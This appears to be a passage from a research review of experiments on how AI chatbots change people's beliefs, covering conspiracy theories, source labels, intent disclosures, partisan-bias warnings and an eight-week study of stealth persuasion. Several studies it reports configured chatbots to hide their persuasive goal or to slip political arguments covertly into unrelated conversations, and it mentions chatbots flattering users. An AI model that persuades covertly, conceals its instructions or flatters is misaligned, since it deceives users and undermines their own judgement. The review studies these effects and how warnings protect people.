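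However, the ban on reasoning may have made the chatbot worse in other ways. It removed facts, sources and logic together, so the experiment can't show which of them matters most. It also made the conversation odd, because the chatbot didn't discuss the evidence people had just set out. About 24% of participants in this group complained that it was off topic or superficial, compared with 4% in the other groups. The chatbot may therefore have lost some of its influence because people were irritated at being ignored.

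The results for the other versions are also less precise than the table suggests. With these group sizes, the first experiment had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was more than half the size of the standard effect. Announcing persuasive intent reduced the effect by an estimated 1.8 points, but the interval ran from a loss of 6.1 to a gain of 2.5, so the announcement could have removed over half of the chatbot's influence or none of it. Costello and colleagues estimate that the single message kept 79% of the effect of a full conversation, with a range from 58% to 101%. Apparent neutrality and conversation are therefore unlikely to be essential to the effect, but either could still contribute a good deal.

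Facts seem to matter in elections too. According to PsyPost, Lin and colleagues' chatbots lost more than half their persuasive power when the researchers stopped them from using facts and evidence.

### What people said had persuaded them

After the first experiment, Costello and colleagues asked people whose belief had fallen what they found persuasive about the AI's comments, and asked everyone else why they were not persuaded. GPT-4o sorted the answers into fifteen themes. There were 1,058 usable answers, excluding those from the group without facts.

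People whose belief had fallen overwhelmingly mentioned facts, evidence and logic. Far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. Those whose belief hadn't fallen often complained that the AI's answers lacked depth or evidence, but some also thought the AI was biased towards an official story or didn't trust AI in general (one wrote of having "zero trust in AI").

These explanations fit the view, but they are weaker evidence than the comparisons between groups. People often can't tell what changed their minds. The question also invited answers about content, because it asked what was persuasive about the AI's comments, not why the person had believed them. Someone who accepted a statistic because a computer supplied it might report that the statistic was convincing. The complaints are also ambiguous, since distrust can be the real reason someone rejects an argument or an excuse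 for rejecting it.

### Changing who people think is speaking

A more direct test keeps the arguments the same and changes their apparent source. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue with 955 people about either a conspiracy theory or another belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. They told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an expert, and also varied whether the chatbot wrote in a human-like style.

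Belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs. Neither the label nor the style made a detectable difference. Boissin and colleagues report a Bayes factor of about 518,000, meaning that the data were that many times more probable under a model in which label and style have no effect than under a larger model with six additional effects and interactions. The evidence against each of the six may still be modest, because a factor of 9 against each would produce roughly the same number.

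It is also unclear how many people thought they were talking to a human. The researchers never said that the expert was human, and only 45% of the people in that group clearly described their partner as human afterwards. Another 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI didn't change the result, but excluding people based on beliefs they formed during an experiment can make the groups less comparable.

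In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) used short written messages, so participants given the same topic read identical text. GPT-4o wrote one message for each of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers chose topics on which few people have firm opinions, so that any effect of a label would be easier to detect. They told some of the 1,601 American participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had written it, and told the rest nothing about its author.

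Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points on average. It rose 1.0 point less with the AI label than with the human one (95% confidence interval from 2.9 less to 0.8 more), and the AI label made almost no difference compared with no label (from 1.7 less to 2.0 more). These intervals are much narrower than those in the conspiracy experiments, and they rule out a large penalty for the AI label but not a small one. Among people who believed the label they saw, support rose 1.8 points less with the AI label than with the human one, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.063). Older participants responded less to the message when it carried the AI label.

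Other experiments did find that the supposed source mattered. In *Artificial Influence?*, a 2025 preprint by Natasha Goel and co-authors, 1,690 Americans who held at least one false or unsupported belief talked with ChatGPT-4o for up to five rounds. The researchers told each person that their partner was ChatGPT, an expert on the topic, or another survey participant who disagreed with them. Across all three groups, 29% of people switched to the accurate version of the belief. Compared with people told they were talking to a survey participant, those told it was an expert lost significantly more certainty, but those told it was ChatGPT did not.

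Goel (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, infers that the strength of the content may matter more than who people think is delivering it. But content alone doesn't easily explain the expert label's advantage, since the same model conducted all the conversations. The label might make people pay more attention or be more willing to accept claims they can't check. Participants' views of AI as objective and knowledgeable did not predict how much ChatGPT changed their views on the topics discussed, which suggests that any benefit of credibility doesn't simply come from liking AI. Goel also expects AI messages to lose influence if public trust in AI falls.

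### What it means when a label has no effect

A label has to change trust before its lack of effect on influence can count as evidence that trust doesn't matter. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, most people believed the label about who wrote the message, but they judged the message equally accurate whichever author it named. The label seems to have changed neither perceived accuracy nor influence, so the result doesn't show a gap between them.

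The studies also compared respectable sources. Gallegos and colleagues described the AI as an expert, and Boissin and colleagues compared an AI with an expert. Neither team told anyone that the source was dishonest or had something to gain. Their results suggest that people don't much mind learning that a good argument came from a machine, but they don't show that arguments work equally well from a source people distrust.

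The announcement in *Just the Facts* comes closer, because it revealed a motive. But the instructions then reminded the same participants that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, so they could reasonably have concluded that it only wanted to correct a mistake. Announcing persuasive intent has reduced influence in some political experiments, where people may suspect a less innocent motive.

Labeling an argument as AI-written can also have opposite effects. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports that people were more receptive to arguments against their own position when they thought AI had written them. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by AI rather than by a human. Openness and perceived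 persuasiveness are not the same as a change of belief. If people find AI both less partisan and less competent, the two effects could cancel out, and a label would appear to have no effect even though both perceptions mattered.

*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people with negative attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines argued with Claude Sonnet 4 about a COVID-19 conspiracy theory. Compared with a chat about the fire service, the conversation reduced belief in the theory by 7.9 points when people thought they were talking to an AI and by 13.8 points when they thought they were talking to a person. The supposed person was a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training, so medical expertise can't explain the larger effect. Participants rated the supposed AI about half a standard deviation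 less neutral than the supposed person, and in the paper's statistical analysis this accounted for roughly two thirds of the difference in influence.

This is the strongest evidence against the view among the labelling experiments, but it has two weaknesses. The researchers removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human but did no equivalent screening in the AI group, so the people left in the human group may have been more trusting. They also measured neutrality after the conversation, when people who had changed their minds had a reason to describe their partner as fair. Ballot and colleagues suggest that their result differs from Boissin and colleagues' because health is more personal than most conspiracy theories and because people have grown warier of chatbots.

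The warning about AI-generated misinformation described earlier showed the opposite pattern, lowering trust without detectably reducing influence. The labelling results don't settle whether the view is right, because they fit it well when the source remains respectable but much less consistently when people have reason to doubt it.

### Whether the facts have to be true

People who respond to evidence should respond more to good evidence than to bad. The number of facts alone doesn't seem to explain the results on conspiracy theories. Shorter answers contained about a third fewer factual claims than standard ones and worked at least as well on average. Across 1,963 conversations in the two experiments, Costello and colleagues found essentially no relation between the number of specific, checkable claims and the fall in belief. A better predictor was how heavily the chatbot's first message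 relied on rebutting the person's own claims, by giving contrary evidence, offering other explanations or pointing out flaws in the reasoning. Belief fell about 4.9 points more when the first message scored one standard deviation higher on this measure.

In the 2025 political experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, strategies that produced more claims were generally more persuasive. One possible reason for the difference is that a conspiracy theory may depend on a few specific points. Someone who thinks the moon landing was staged because the flag appeared to wave needs to hear about the rod along its top edge, and twenty other facts about the Apollo programme may add little. An opinion on taxation or immigration usually depends on many considerations, so further claims are more likely to address one that matters.

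The effect of truth is harder to isolate, because the chatbots in *Just the Facts* usually argued for true conclusions. An AI model with web access judged about 70% of the beliefs in the first experiment false or mostly false. The standard conversation reduced belief by 13.4 points among people who held these beliefs, compared with 11.0 points among all participants. Belief that the moon landing was a hoax fell by about 21 points across the versions with facts, while beliefs about MKUltra, a mind-control programme that the CIA really ran, didn't fall at all. This is what one would expect if true conclusions are easier to argue for. But only seventeen people discussed MKUltra, and when Costello and colleagues compared topics against a control group in the second experiment, they found no significant differences.

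In the political experiments, the instructions that made chatbots most persuasive also made them less accurate, so persuasion doesn't depend on accuracy in any simple way. People may be responding to whatever looks like relevant evidence. To find out how much truth adds, researchers would need to vary it separately, for instance by comparing real facts with equally specific invented ones, or by having chatbots argue both for and against conspiracy theories.

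### Whether influence through evidence bypasses reason

If chatbots do persuade mainly with evidence, their influence isn't necessarily manipulation, because a person can examine a relevant argument, compare it with what they already know and reject it. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, goes further and welcomes the persuasiveness of these systems.

Some evidence suggests that people do weigh what they read. Costello and colleagues reanalysed data from one of their 2024 experiments and found that the conversation had a larger effect on people who said that beliefs should change with the evidence, by 3.7 points for each standard deviation on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking. This pattern would have no obvious explanation if the chatbot were simply overwhelming people's judgement. However, people completed the questionnaire about twelve days after the conversation, so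 being persuaded might have led some of them to describe themselves as more open-minded.

However, much of the evidence a chatbot offers is testimony. A reader can follow the reasoning that thousands of people would struggle to keep a faked moon landing secret for fifty years, no matter who points this out. But when a chatbot reports what an official investigation found, the reader has to trust that the investigation exists and that the chatbot described it correctly. Nearly half the claims in the first experiment were specific statements about events, records or physical evidence, which few people could check during a short conversation.

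An invented example shows how much trust should matter for claims like these. Suppose someone is 80% sure of a conspiracy theory, and that a certain document has an 80% chance of existing if the theory is false but only a 20% chance if it is true. Someone who sees the document for themselves should lower their belief from 80% to

(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.50.

Now suppose that they only hear of the document from a source that always mentions it if it exists and invents it half the time if it doesn't. They would hear of it with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 if the theory is true, and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 if it is false. Their belief should then fall only to

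(0.8 × 0.6) / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.73.

When people doubt the source's honesty, the amount they can reasonably change their minds falls by more than three quarters. Whether they are right to remain influenced after a warning therefore depends on the warning's content. People who learn that a chatbot is meant to persuade them can sensibly continue to believe its facts if they think it reports them correctly. But if they learn that it makes things up, they should discount every claim they can't check.

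This defence of persisting influence is weaker for flattery. When a chatbot tells a user that they behaved reasonably in a quarrel, it may offer little beyond its approval, and a user who has just read that it approves of nearly everyone has good reason to disregard that approval.

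## The view that trust and perceived motive still limit influence

A third view holds that people discount a chatbot once they have a reason to be suspicious of it, for instance if they learn that it works for a campaign or leans towards a party they oppose. Telling them only that a good argument came from a machine gives them no such reason, and seldom weakens the argument much. Three papers from 2026, with 6,852 participants in total, support this view. In each, a short message before a political conversation cut the chatbot's influence by about a quarter to a half.

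### How people cope with persuaders

The idea predates chatbots. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) argued that persuasion researchers had ignored what ordinary people know about persuasion. People learn what persuaders want and which tactics they use, and they draw on this knowledge when they think someone is trying to persuade them. A shopper who hears that only two coats are left at this price may recognise a sales tactic and stop treating the remark as information about the stock.

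Recognising the tactic usually makes the shopper somewhat resistant, though the coat may still be worth buying. *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of others), reports that persuasion knowledge mostly leads people to judge marketers' actions less favourably, although findings vary considerably. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content*, Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues pooled 61 papers and found that disclosing sponsorship lowers credibility and makes attitudes to the brand less favourable.

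Psychologists have studied warnings about persuasion since the early 1960s. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, pooled experiments in which people were warned of a message opposing their views and found that the warnings made people more resistant once the message arrived. They also cite an earlier synthesis of 12 studies, in which the average correlation between warning and resistance was 0.18 (about d = 0.37).

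This resistance has two main explanations. One is that a warning makes people think harder about defending their opinion. They rehearse their reasons for it and counterargue, which means they produce objections to a message while receiving it. The other is reactance, in which people resent a threat to their freedom to think as they like and resist changing their minds, whatever the topic.

Wood and Quinn also found an exception on topics that mattered less to people, where a warning made them move towards the persuader's position before they had heard the message. Wood and Quinn suggest that these people wanted to avoid the embarrassment of being won over later. So the opinions people report after a warning can reflect how they want to appear, a problem that also affects the experiments with chatbots.

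### A chatbot that leans towards the other party

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who held a view of economics that orthodox academic economists reject. There were six such views:

- a government in financial difficulty should cut spending as a household would
- rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing
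- a job taken by an immigrant is one fewer for a citizen
- trade deficits are bad because factories shrink and jobs leave
- tax cuts pay for themselves
- buying American-made products makes the country wealthier

Participants chose between each misconception and an opposing statement, then rated their agreement with their choice from 0 to 4. GPT-4.1 spent three rounds arguing for the economists' position on one misconception that the participant at least moderately agreed with. Its instructions were to be as persuasive as possible without fabricating evidence.

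Before the conversation, a control group saw a waiting screen with no information. Another group read a general notice that no AI system is perfectly neutral and that they should treat its answers as helpful tools, not as the last word. The two remaining groups read that ChatGPT's training data was skewed against their own side. Republicans read about left-leaning material from mainstream media and universities, and Democrats read about right-leaning material from cable news and X.

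For one of these two groups, the researchers strengthened the message with facts about Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Republicans learned that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, while Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Participants also saw a real photograph of him with a politician from the opposing party.

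Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points in the control group, 0.93 points with the lighter partisan message and 0.86 with the stronger one. The stronger message thus reduced the shift by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%), and the lighter one by 23% (9% to 35%). Complete reversals, in which someone ended up with no agreement at all or switched to the economists' statement, occurred in 34.4% of the control group and 22.1% of the stronger-message group. The undirected notice made no detectable difference.

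The 28% probably understates the loss of influence. DiGiuseppe and Robison selected people for agreeing with a misconception and had no group that chatted about something else, so part of the 1.20-point change is likely to be regression to the mean. Random assignment should make that part about equal in every group. If it were 0.20 points in each group, the chatbot's influence would have fallen from 1.00 to 0.66 points, a loss of 34%.

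People's opinion of the chatbot fell along with its influence. Participants given the stronger message rated the chatbot's arguments less persuasive (d = −0.31), were less willing to use ChatGPT to challenge their opinions again (d = −0.20), and trusted AI chatbots in general slightly less (d = −0.10). The researchers detected no difference in the message's effect between strong and weak partisans, or between people who already trusted AI a lot and those who did not. But the experiment was not designed to compare these subgroups and could easily have missed modest differences.

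The chatbot that people discounted had been instructed to be truthful and was correcting what the researchers regarded as mistakes. People resisted it because of messages that described the same system in opposite ways to the two parties. A politician who calls a chatbot biased could therefore make supporters resist its corrections as well as its manipulation.

### How the researchers scored the arguing

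DiGiuseppe and Robison used the transcripts to check whether people stopped making an effort, dismissed the chatbot's evidence, or argued with it after a partisan message. They measured effort by counting the words each person wrote, and used another model, GPT-5 mini, to rate how dismissive and argumentative people were.

The judge read two conversations at a time and decided which human was more argumentative, or declared a tie. Being argumentative included challenging the assistant, demanding justification and making counterarguments. The researchers paired each transcript with 15 others chosen at random. Each transcript was also chosen as a partner for others, so it appeared in about 30 comparisons. The researchers then repeated the procedure for dismissiveness.

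A Bradley–Terry model, a method that can also rank chess players from their wins and losses, turned these verdicts into scores. If two people's scores are a and b, the model assumes that the judge will pick the first person with probability

eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

Two people with equal scores would each win half of their comparisons with each other, while someone with a score one unit higher would win 73%. The model finds the scores that best fit all the verdicts. Thirty verdicts leave each person's score fairly uncertain, so the researchers repeated their analysis with ten sets of plausible scores and combined the results.

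People who saw the stronger partisan message wrote more and argued more than the control group, but were not detectably more dismissive. This suggests that they were defending their position rather than disengaging. Length may explain part of the result, since people who write more have more room for objections and a judge may mistake length for argument.

### Telling people what the chatbot is for

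In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) compared an identity label with an intent disclosure, a notice stating what the chatbot has been instructed to persuade users of and how. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each rated one of 60 policies and then talked for two to six rounds with GPT-5.6 Terra, which argued for the policy on behalf of an unnamed campaign. The researchers chose policies on which Hackenburg and colleagues had found relatively large effects, and reused that team's most effective instructions, which were to persuade with facts and evidence and to hide the model's goal.

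One group saw no notice. Another saw a card with the EU's official "AI generated" badge and a sentence explaining that their conversation partner was a chatbot, followed by a banner throughout the chat. For the intent disclosure, the researchers added to this card the position the chatbot would argue for, a statement that it had been instructed not to admit this, and the text of its instructions. This group's banner included the words "this AI chatbot is instructed to change your opinion". The chatbot's server had no information about which notice a participant had seen, so the model could not adapt to it.

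Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a notice, 13.1 with the identity label and 6.3 with the intent disclosure. Before collecting data, the researchers set 3.7 points (about d = 0.15) as the smallest effect of interest. The identity label's estimated effect on influence was 0.06 points (90% confidence interval from −1.97 to 2.08), which was negligible by that standard in an equivalence test.

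The label added little information. In the group that saw no label, 98% of people still knew that they had talked with an AI, and 29.5% mistakenly remembered seeing a label.

The table gives the estimated effects, adjusted for people's starting attitudes. The last column shows the effects of the intent disclosure in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Identity label compared with no notice | Intent disclosure compared with identity label | d |
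|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the policy (0–100) | 0.06 | −6.83 | −0.25 |
| Warmth towards the chatbot (0–100) | 1.35 | −5.02 | −0.22 |
| Perceived manipulation (1–7) | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| Counterarguing (1–7) | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Awareness of being persuaded (1–7) | −0.14 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Anger (1–7) | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Acceptability of the campaign's methods (1–7) | −0.05 | −0.34 | −0.24 |
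| Support for penalising the campaign (1–7) | −0.04 | 0.35 | 0.28 |

The intent disclosure detectably changed everything in the table except anger, which stayed close to the bottom of the scale in all three groups. This fits the explanation that warnings make people think harder in their own defence better than reactance does. People who saw the intent disclosure did not become very hostile to the chatbot either, and their average warmth towards it was still close to 60 out of 100. On average, they leaned towards disagreeing that it had tried to manipulate them (about 3.2 out of 7), although they had just seen its instructions.

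People's chat messages support their answers about counterarguing. The researchers searched the messages for phrases of explicit disagreement, such as "not convinced" and "I doubt". These appeared in messages from 15.5% of people who had seen the intent disclosure, compared with 7.1% of those who had seen no notice and 7.5% of those who had seen the identity label. Anyone could stop after two rounds, but people who had seen the intent disclosure wrote slightly more messages than those who had seen no notice (3.4 on average, compared with 3.0), so they did not resist the chatbot by leaving early.

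The experiment can't show which part of the intent disclosure reduced the chatbot's influence. Some people may have reacted mainly to learning that the chatbot had been told to hide its goal, which is more alarming than learning that a campaign wants support. About a fifth of the people who saw the disclosure didn't correctly recall it afterwards. If it affected only the people who recalled it correctly, the reduction among them would be about 8.6 points.

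The estimated effect was a reduction for all 60 policies, though the statistical method pulls each policy's estimate towards the average, which makes this consistency less remarkable. The researchers also divided the policies into two halves by how persuadable people had been on them in the earlier research, and found the reduction in both.

### A warning that lowered influence and left general trust alone

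People can also become more resistant to persuasion without learning anything about the particular chatbot they are using. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a general warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants read that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue.

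In one experiment with 1,992 people, GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy, using either facts or emotional appeals. The researchers measured influence by averaging five answers, one of which was a choice between two charities for a $100 donation. The other experiment, with 1,216 people and Grok 4.5, covered fifteen questions, including the minimum wage, the death penalty and same-sex marriage. In both, the chatbot argued against the participant's starting opinion, or for a randomly chosen side if that opinion was near the middle.

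The general warning reduced the shift in opinion on housing by 1.81 points (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 2.89). The estimated reduction in the Grok experiment was larger, at 3.23 points, but much less precise, with an interval that just included zero. Some participants in that experiment saw a more specific warning that included the position the chatbot would argue for. It reduced the shift by 3.50 points, which was not detectably more than the general warning did.

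Pooling the results, Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings cut persuasion by 48.1% (36.8% to 59.5%). Dropout may have distorted this estimate, because 11.6% of people assigned to the specific warning failed to finish, compared with 7.9% of the control group in that experiment. Excluding that warning addresses the problem and lowers the estimate to 45.9%.

Opinions in the control groups moved by a pooled average of 8.42 points, and the warnings reduced the shift by a pooled average of 2.06 points, about a quarter of that movement rather than the headline 48%. Dividing one average by the other does not give a better estimate than 48%, because the two averages weight the topics differently and the interval for the 8.42 runs from 0.50 to 16.34. But the 48% should not be read as a typical shift of 8.4 points shrinking to 4.4. As in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, some of the movement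 in the control groups may also have been regression to the mean. If so, the chatbots had less influence to begin with, and the warnings removed a larger share of it.

Orchinik and Rand asked people how much they trusted generative AI before and after the conversation. The warnings lowered this trust by an estimated 0.83 points on a 100-point scale, with an interval from a 2.35-point fall to a 0.69-point rise. The warnings thus reduced influence without a detectable change in trust. This gap between perception and influence is in the opposite direction from the one Ibrahim and colleagues found with sycophancy warnings.

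Orchinik and Rand did not report an equivalence test for trust, but the interval is consistent with only a small fall. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, for instance, a fall of 2.35 points would be about d = 0.09.

A more serious doubt is that the question may have measured the wrong kind of trust. It concerned generative AI as a whole, and someone can still trust AI for recipes or tax forms while doubting a chatbot arguing for the death penalty. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the stronger partisan message lowered ratings of the particular conversation about three times as much as it lowered trust in AI chatbots generally. Orchinik and Rand's result therefore shows a gap between influence and trust in the technology, but people may have trusted the chatbot they were talking to less. That would fit the third view well, since it predicts that people will withhold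 belief from a source whose motive they suspect, even if they still trust AI in general.

### Whether arguing back causes the resistance

Both partisan messages and intent disclosures made people counterargue more, but this may not be why they resisted persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked about counterarguing after people had given their final opinion, so those who had not changed their minds may have remembered objecting, whatever the real reason.

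Experiments that used another method to change how much people argued offer some support. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies, conducted with S. Jung, in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking with another person. Those who believed they were talking with an AI argued less and were more persuaded. Pilot participants had rated AI as harder to persuade than people. Many said this was because it had no real opinions or because its position was fixed in advance, so they saw little point in arguing with it.

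By that reasoning, an intent disclosure should discourage arguing, because it confirms that someone has fixed the chatbot's position. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, it made people argue more. Perhaps people usually argue to persuade the other side, and a warning also gives them a reason to defend their own opinion. Tomaino's result also conflicts with that of Ballot and colleagues, who found that a supposed human was more persuasive than a supposed AI about COVID-19 conspiracy theories. A label evidently changes more than how much people argue.

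To test directly whether warnings protect people mainly by prompting them to counterargue, researchers could warn all participants and then keep some of them too busy to think of objections. If the warning protected the busy participants as well as the others, counterarguing could not be the main cause of the protection.

### Influence that remains after a warning

Someone who thinks that influence survives distrust can accept all three sets of results and point to how much influence remained. Under DiGiuseppe and Robison's strongest message, 72% of the shift remained, and more than one in five people still completely reversed their opinion. Under Orchinik and Rand's warnings, about half of the effect remained.

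Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people a warning that must be close to the most explicit possible, on a card that stayed on the screen for at least ten seconds, and the chatbot still moved them by 6.3 points. Professional canvassers moved people by a similar amount, 6.9 points, in the 2026 experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, although those experiments covered other issues and used a neutral chat for comparison.

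Some of the remaining opinion change may not have come from the chatbot, because these experiments had no neutral groups. But the warnings may also have worked less well than the ratings suggest. A person who has just read that a chatbot is trying to change their opinion could feel foolish admitting that it succeeded, and report less change than there was. All three teams relied largely on what people reported immediately after the conversation, so they can't tell whether people resisted persuasion or were reluctant to admit it.

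Distrusting a source may also not reduce its influence when people know nothing about its purpose. In *The persuasive power of large language models...*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) had 403 Americans debate either government surveillance or the effects of social media with GPT-4o. The researchers introduced it to some as DiscoveryAI, from an American company, and to others as ZhengheAI, from a Chinese one. Before the conversation, people trusted the supposedly Chinese model's benevolence and integrity less (d = 0.26), but considered it equally competent. After the conversation, opinions had moved by about 10 points out of 100 on average, and the researchers detected no difference between the two labels in how far opinions moved or how much people argued.

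The result suggests that influence can survive distrust, but the experiment was small. Its equivalence test ruled out only differences larger than d = 0.28, or roughly 5 points. Suspicion of the Chinese model could therefore have reduced its influence by nearly half, as much as the warnings did in the larger experiments, without the test detecting it.

A chatbot's political leaning does not always matter either. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information...* (2026) reports two experiments in which chatbots configured with a political slant checked news headlines. The chatbots changed people's trust in both true and false headlines, whether or not their politics matched the user's. A perceived mismatch mattered only for headlines that were politically distant from the user. A chatbot checking a headline may seem to have less of a stake in the answer than one trying to change somebody's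 mind about tax cuts.

The third view does not require influence to disappear, however, because a source with a motive can still have useful information. In the earlier example, a document had a 20% chance of existing if a conspiracy theory was true and an 80% chance if it was false, and seeing it should lower someone's belief from 80% to 50%. Now suppose that they only hear of it from a source that always reports it if it exists, and invents it 24% of the time if it doesn't. The probability of hearing about it is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.24 = 0.39 if the theory is true and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.24 = 0.85 if it is false, so the person should move to

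(0.8 × 0.39) / (0.8 × 0.39 + 0.2 × 0.85) = 0.65.

In this example, belief falls by 15 points instead of 30, so halving the influence is the right response to a source that, when it has no evidence, invents some about a quarter of the time. Someone who suspects a chatbot only of choosing true facts that suit its side might reasonably discount it by more or less than half, depending on how much they think it has left out. The half of the influence that remained in these experiments could therefore be a failure to resist or a sensible response to arguments that were partly good. Experiments would need to vary the quality of the evidence as well as the warning to distinguish the two.

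## The view that ordinary use leaves little room for influence

In nearly every experiment described so far, researchers recruited people to have the conversation whose influence they wanted to measure. A fourth view is that such conversations seldom happen when people use chatbots for their own purposes, so the experiments greatly overstate how far chatbots change political opinions. Someone who wants help with a spreadsheet gives a chatbot few chances to argue about taxes, no matter what they think of the chatbot or how good its arguments are. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledged in their 2025 paper that it was unclear how far people would keep up demanding political discussions with AI outside a survey.

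### Eight weeks with a persuasive chatbot

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compared two kinds of persuasion among 3,160 American voters. In overt persuasion, a chatbot spends a whole conversation trying to change the user's mind on a topic. In stealth persuasion, it slips arguments into conversations about other things, as a company might instruct its chatbot to do if it wanted to steer opinion secretly.

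The researchers built a chatbot platform on two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited participants by emailing registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants who already used another AI could bring over a document describing their preferences. For four weeks they did weekly tasks on the platform, such as planning trips and fact-checking political claims. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5, and ended higher than their trust in AI generally. This may have given the chatbot an advantage over the unfamiliar ones used in surveys.

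The researchers then randomly assigned participants to three groups for eight weeks:

- **Stealth (1,422 people).** The chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against each person's existing position on universal basic income (UBI), a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone.
- **Control (1,106 people).** The chatbot had no such instruction.
- **Overt (632 people).** These people used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, then had one conversation in the final survey with a chatbot that openly argued against their position on UBI. The other two groups chatted about autumn instead.

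The stealth instruction was to watch for conversations about jobs, money, taxes, automation, poverty or welfare. The chatbot could then mention UBI and add one or two sentences for or against it, at most once per conversation and "as a natural continuation, not a lecture". The researchers chose UBI because few Americans seem to have firm opinions about it and because it comes up easily in everyday talk about work and money. AI companies might also have a reason to promote it, as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

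Even so, the chatbot had few opportunities to bring up UBI. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to encounter UBI at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. For all three groups, they then added an economic news story to the platform's daily digest and suggested economic topics to its home page. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had encountered UBI. The researchers estimate that reaching that share without the additions would have taken another eleven weeks. The chatbot raised UBI in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations.

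The table compares the two kinds of persuasion. Effects are in standard deviations unless marked otherwise, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. For the hypothetical vote, the researchers counted support for a UBI of $1,500 a month as a vote in favour and any other answer as a vote against.

| | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to UBI, towards the side argued | 0.034 (−0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
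| The same shift in points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Hypothetical vote (percentage points) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |
| "Trying to persuade me" | 0.13 | 1.55 |
| "Felt biased" | 0.12 | 1.28 |

The stealth effect was statistically significant only because the researchers had planned a one-sided test, which checks only for movement in the intended direction. The whole confidence interval lies below d = 0.15, the limit Ibrahim and colleagues used for a negligible effect. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected no effect and showed no sign of one building up.

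### The effect on people whom the argument reached

The 0.034 is an intention-to-treat effect. It compares everyone assigned to the stealth chatbot, including the many who never encountered an argument about UBI, with everyone in the other two groups. This figure is suited to estimating what a company would achieve across all its users, but it doesn't measure how much the argument changed the views of people who encountered it.

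Comparing those people directly with the control group would be misleading, because they had talked about money and work more than others and might have differed in other ways too. The researchers instead worked backwards from the intention-to-treat effect. If the instruction changed nothing for people who never received the argument, then

effect of assignment = share of people reached × effect on those people.

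Being in the stealth group raised the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points. The effect on those people is therefore

0.034 / 0.51 = 0.067,

or 0.068 with unrounded figures (0.000 to 0.136). Statisticians call this the complier average causal effect, because it applies to people who received the argument as a result of being in the stealth group.

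The calculation divides by 51 points rather than the 60% who encountered UBI because some mentions did not argue the assigned side. For example, when the chatbot was supposed to oppose UBI, it often acknowledged the policy's benefits first. The calculation assumes that these weaker mentions had no influence. If they did move people in the intended direction, 0.068 is too high because it attributes that movement to the full arguments.

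The result complicates the claim that laboratory experiments overstate influence mainly because persuasive conversations are rare. Reaching everyone would only have doubled the stealth effect, to about 0.07, which is a fifth of the overt conversation's effect. Most of the tenfold difference must therefore have another cause. An obvious possibility is that the stealth chatbot said less about UBI, since the sentences naming it came to a median of 54 words in a stealth conversation and 212 in an overt one.

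Timing probably also contributed. People in the overt group gave their opinions straight after the conversation, whereas someone in the stealth group might have read two sentences about UBI a month earlier. Among people who had an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey, the complier estimate was 0.14, twice the overall figure. These people may have been unusual, because their own use of the chatbot put them in this group. Velez and colleagues cancelled a follow-up survey four weeks later, so they don't know how long the overt effect lasted. If two fifths of the effect remained after a month, as with GPT-4o in the 2025 experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, it would have been about 0.14, still four times the stealth effect.

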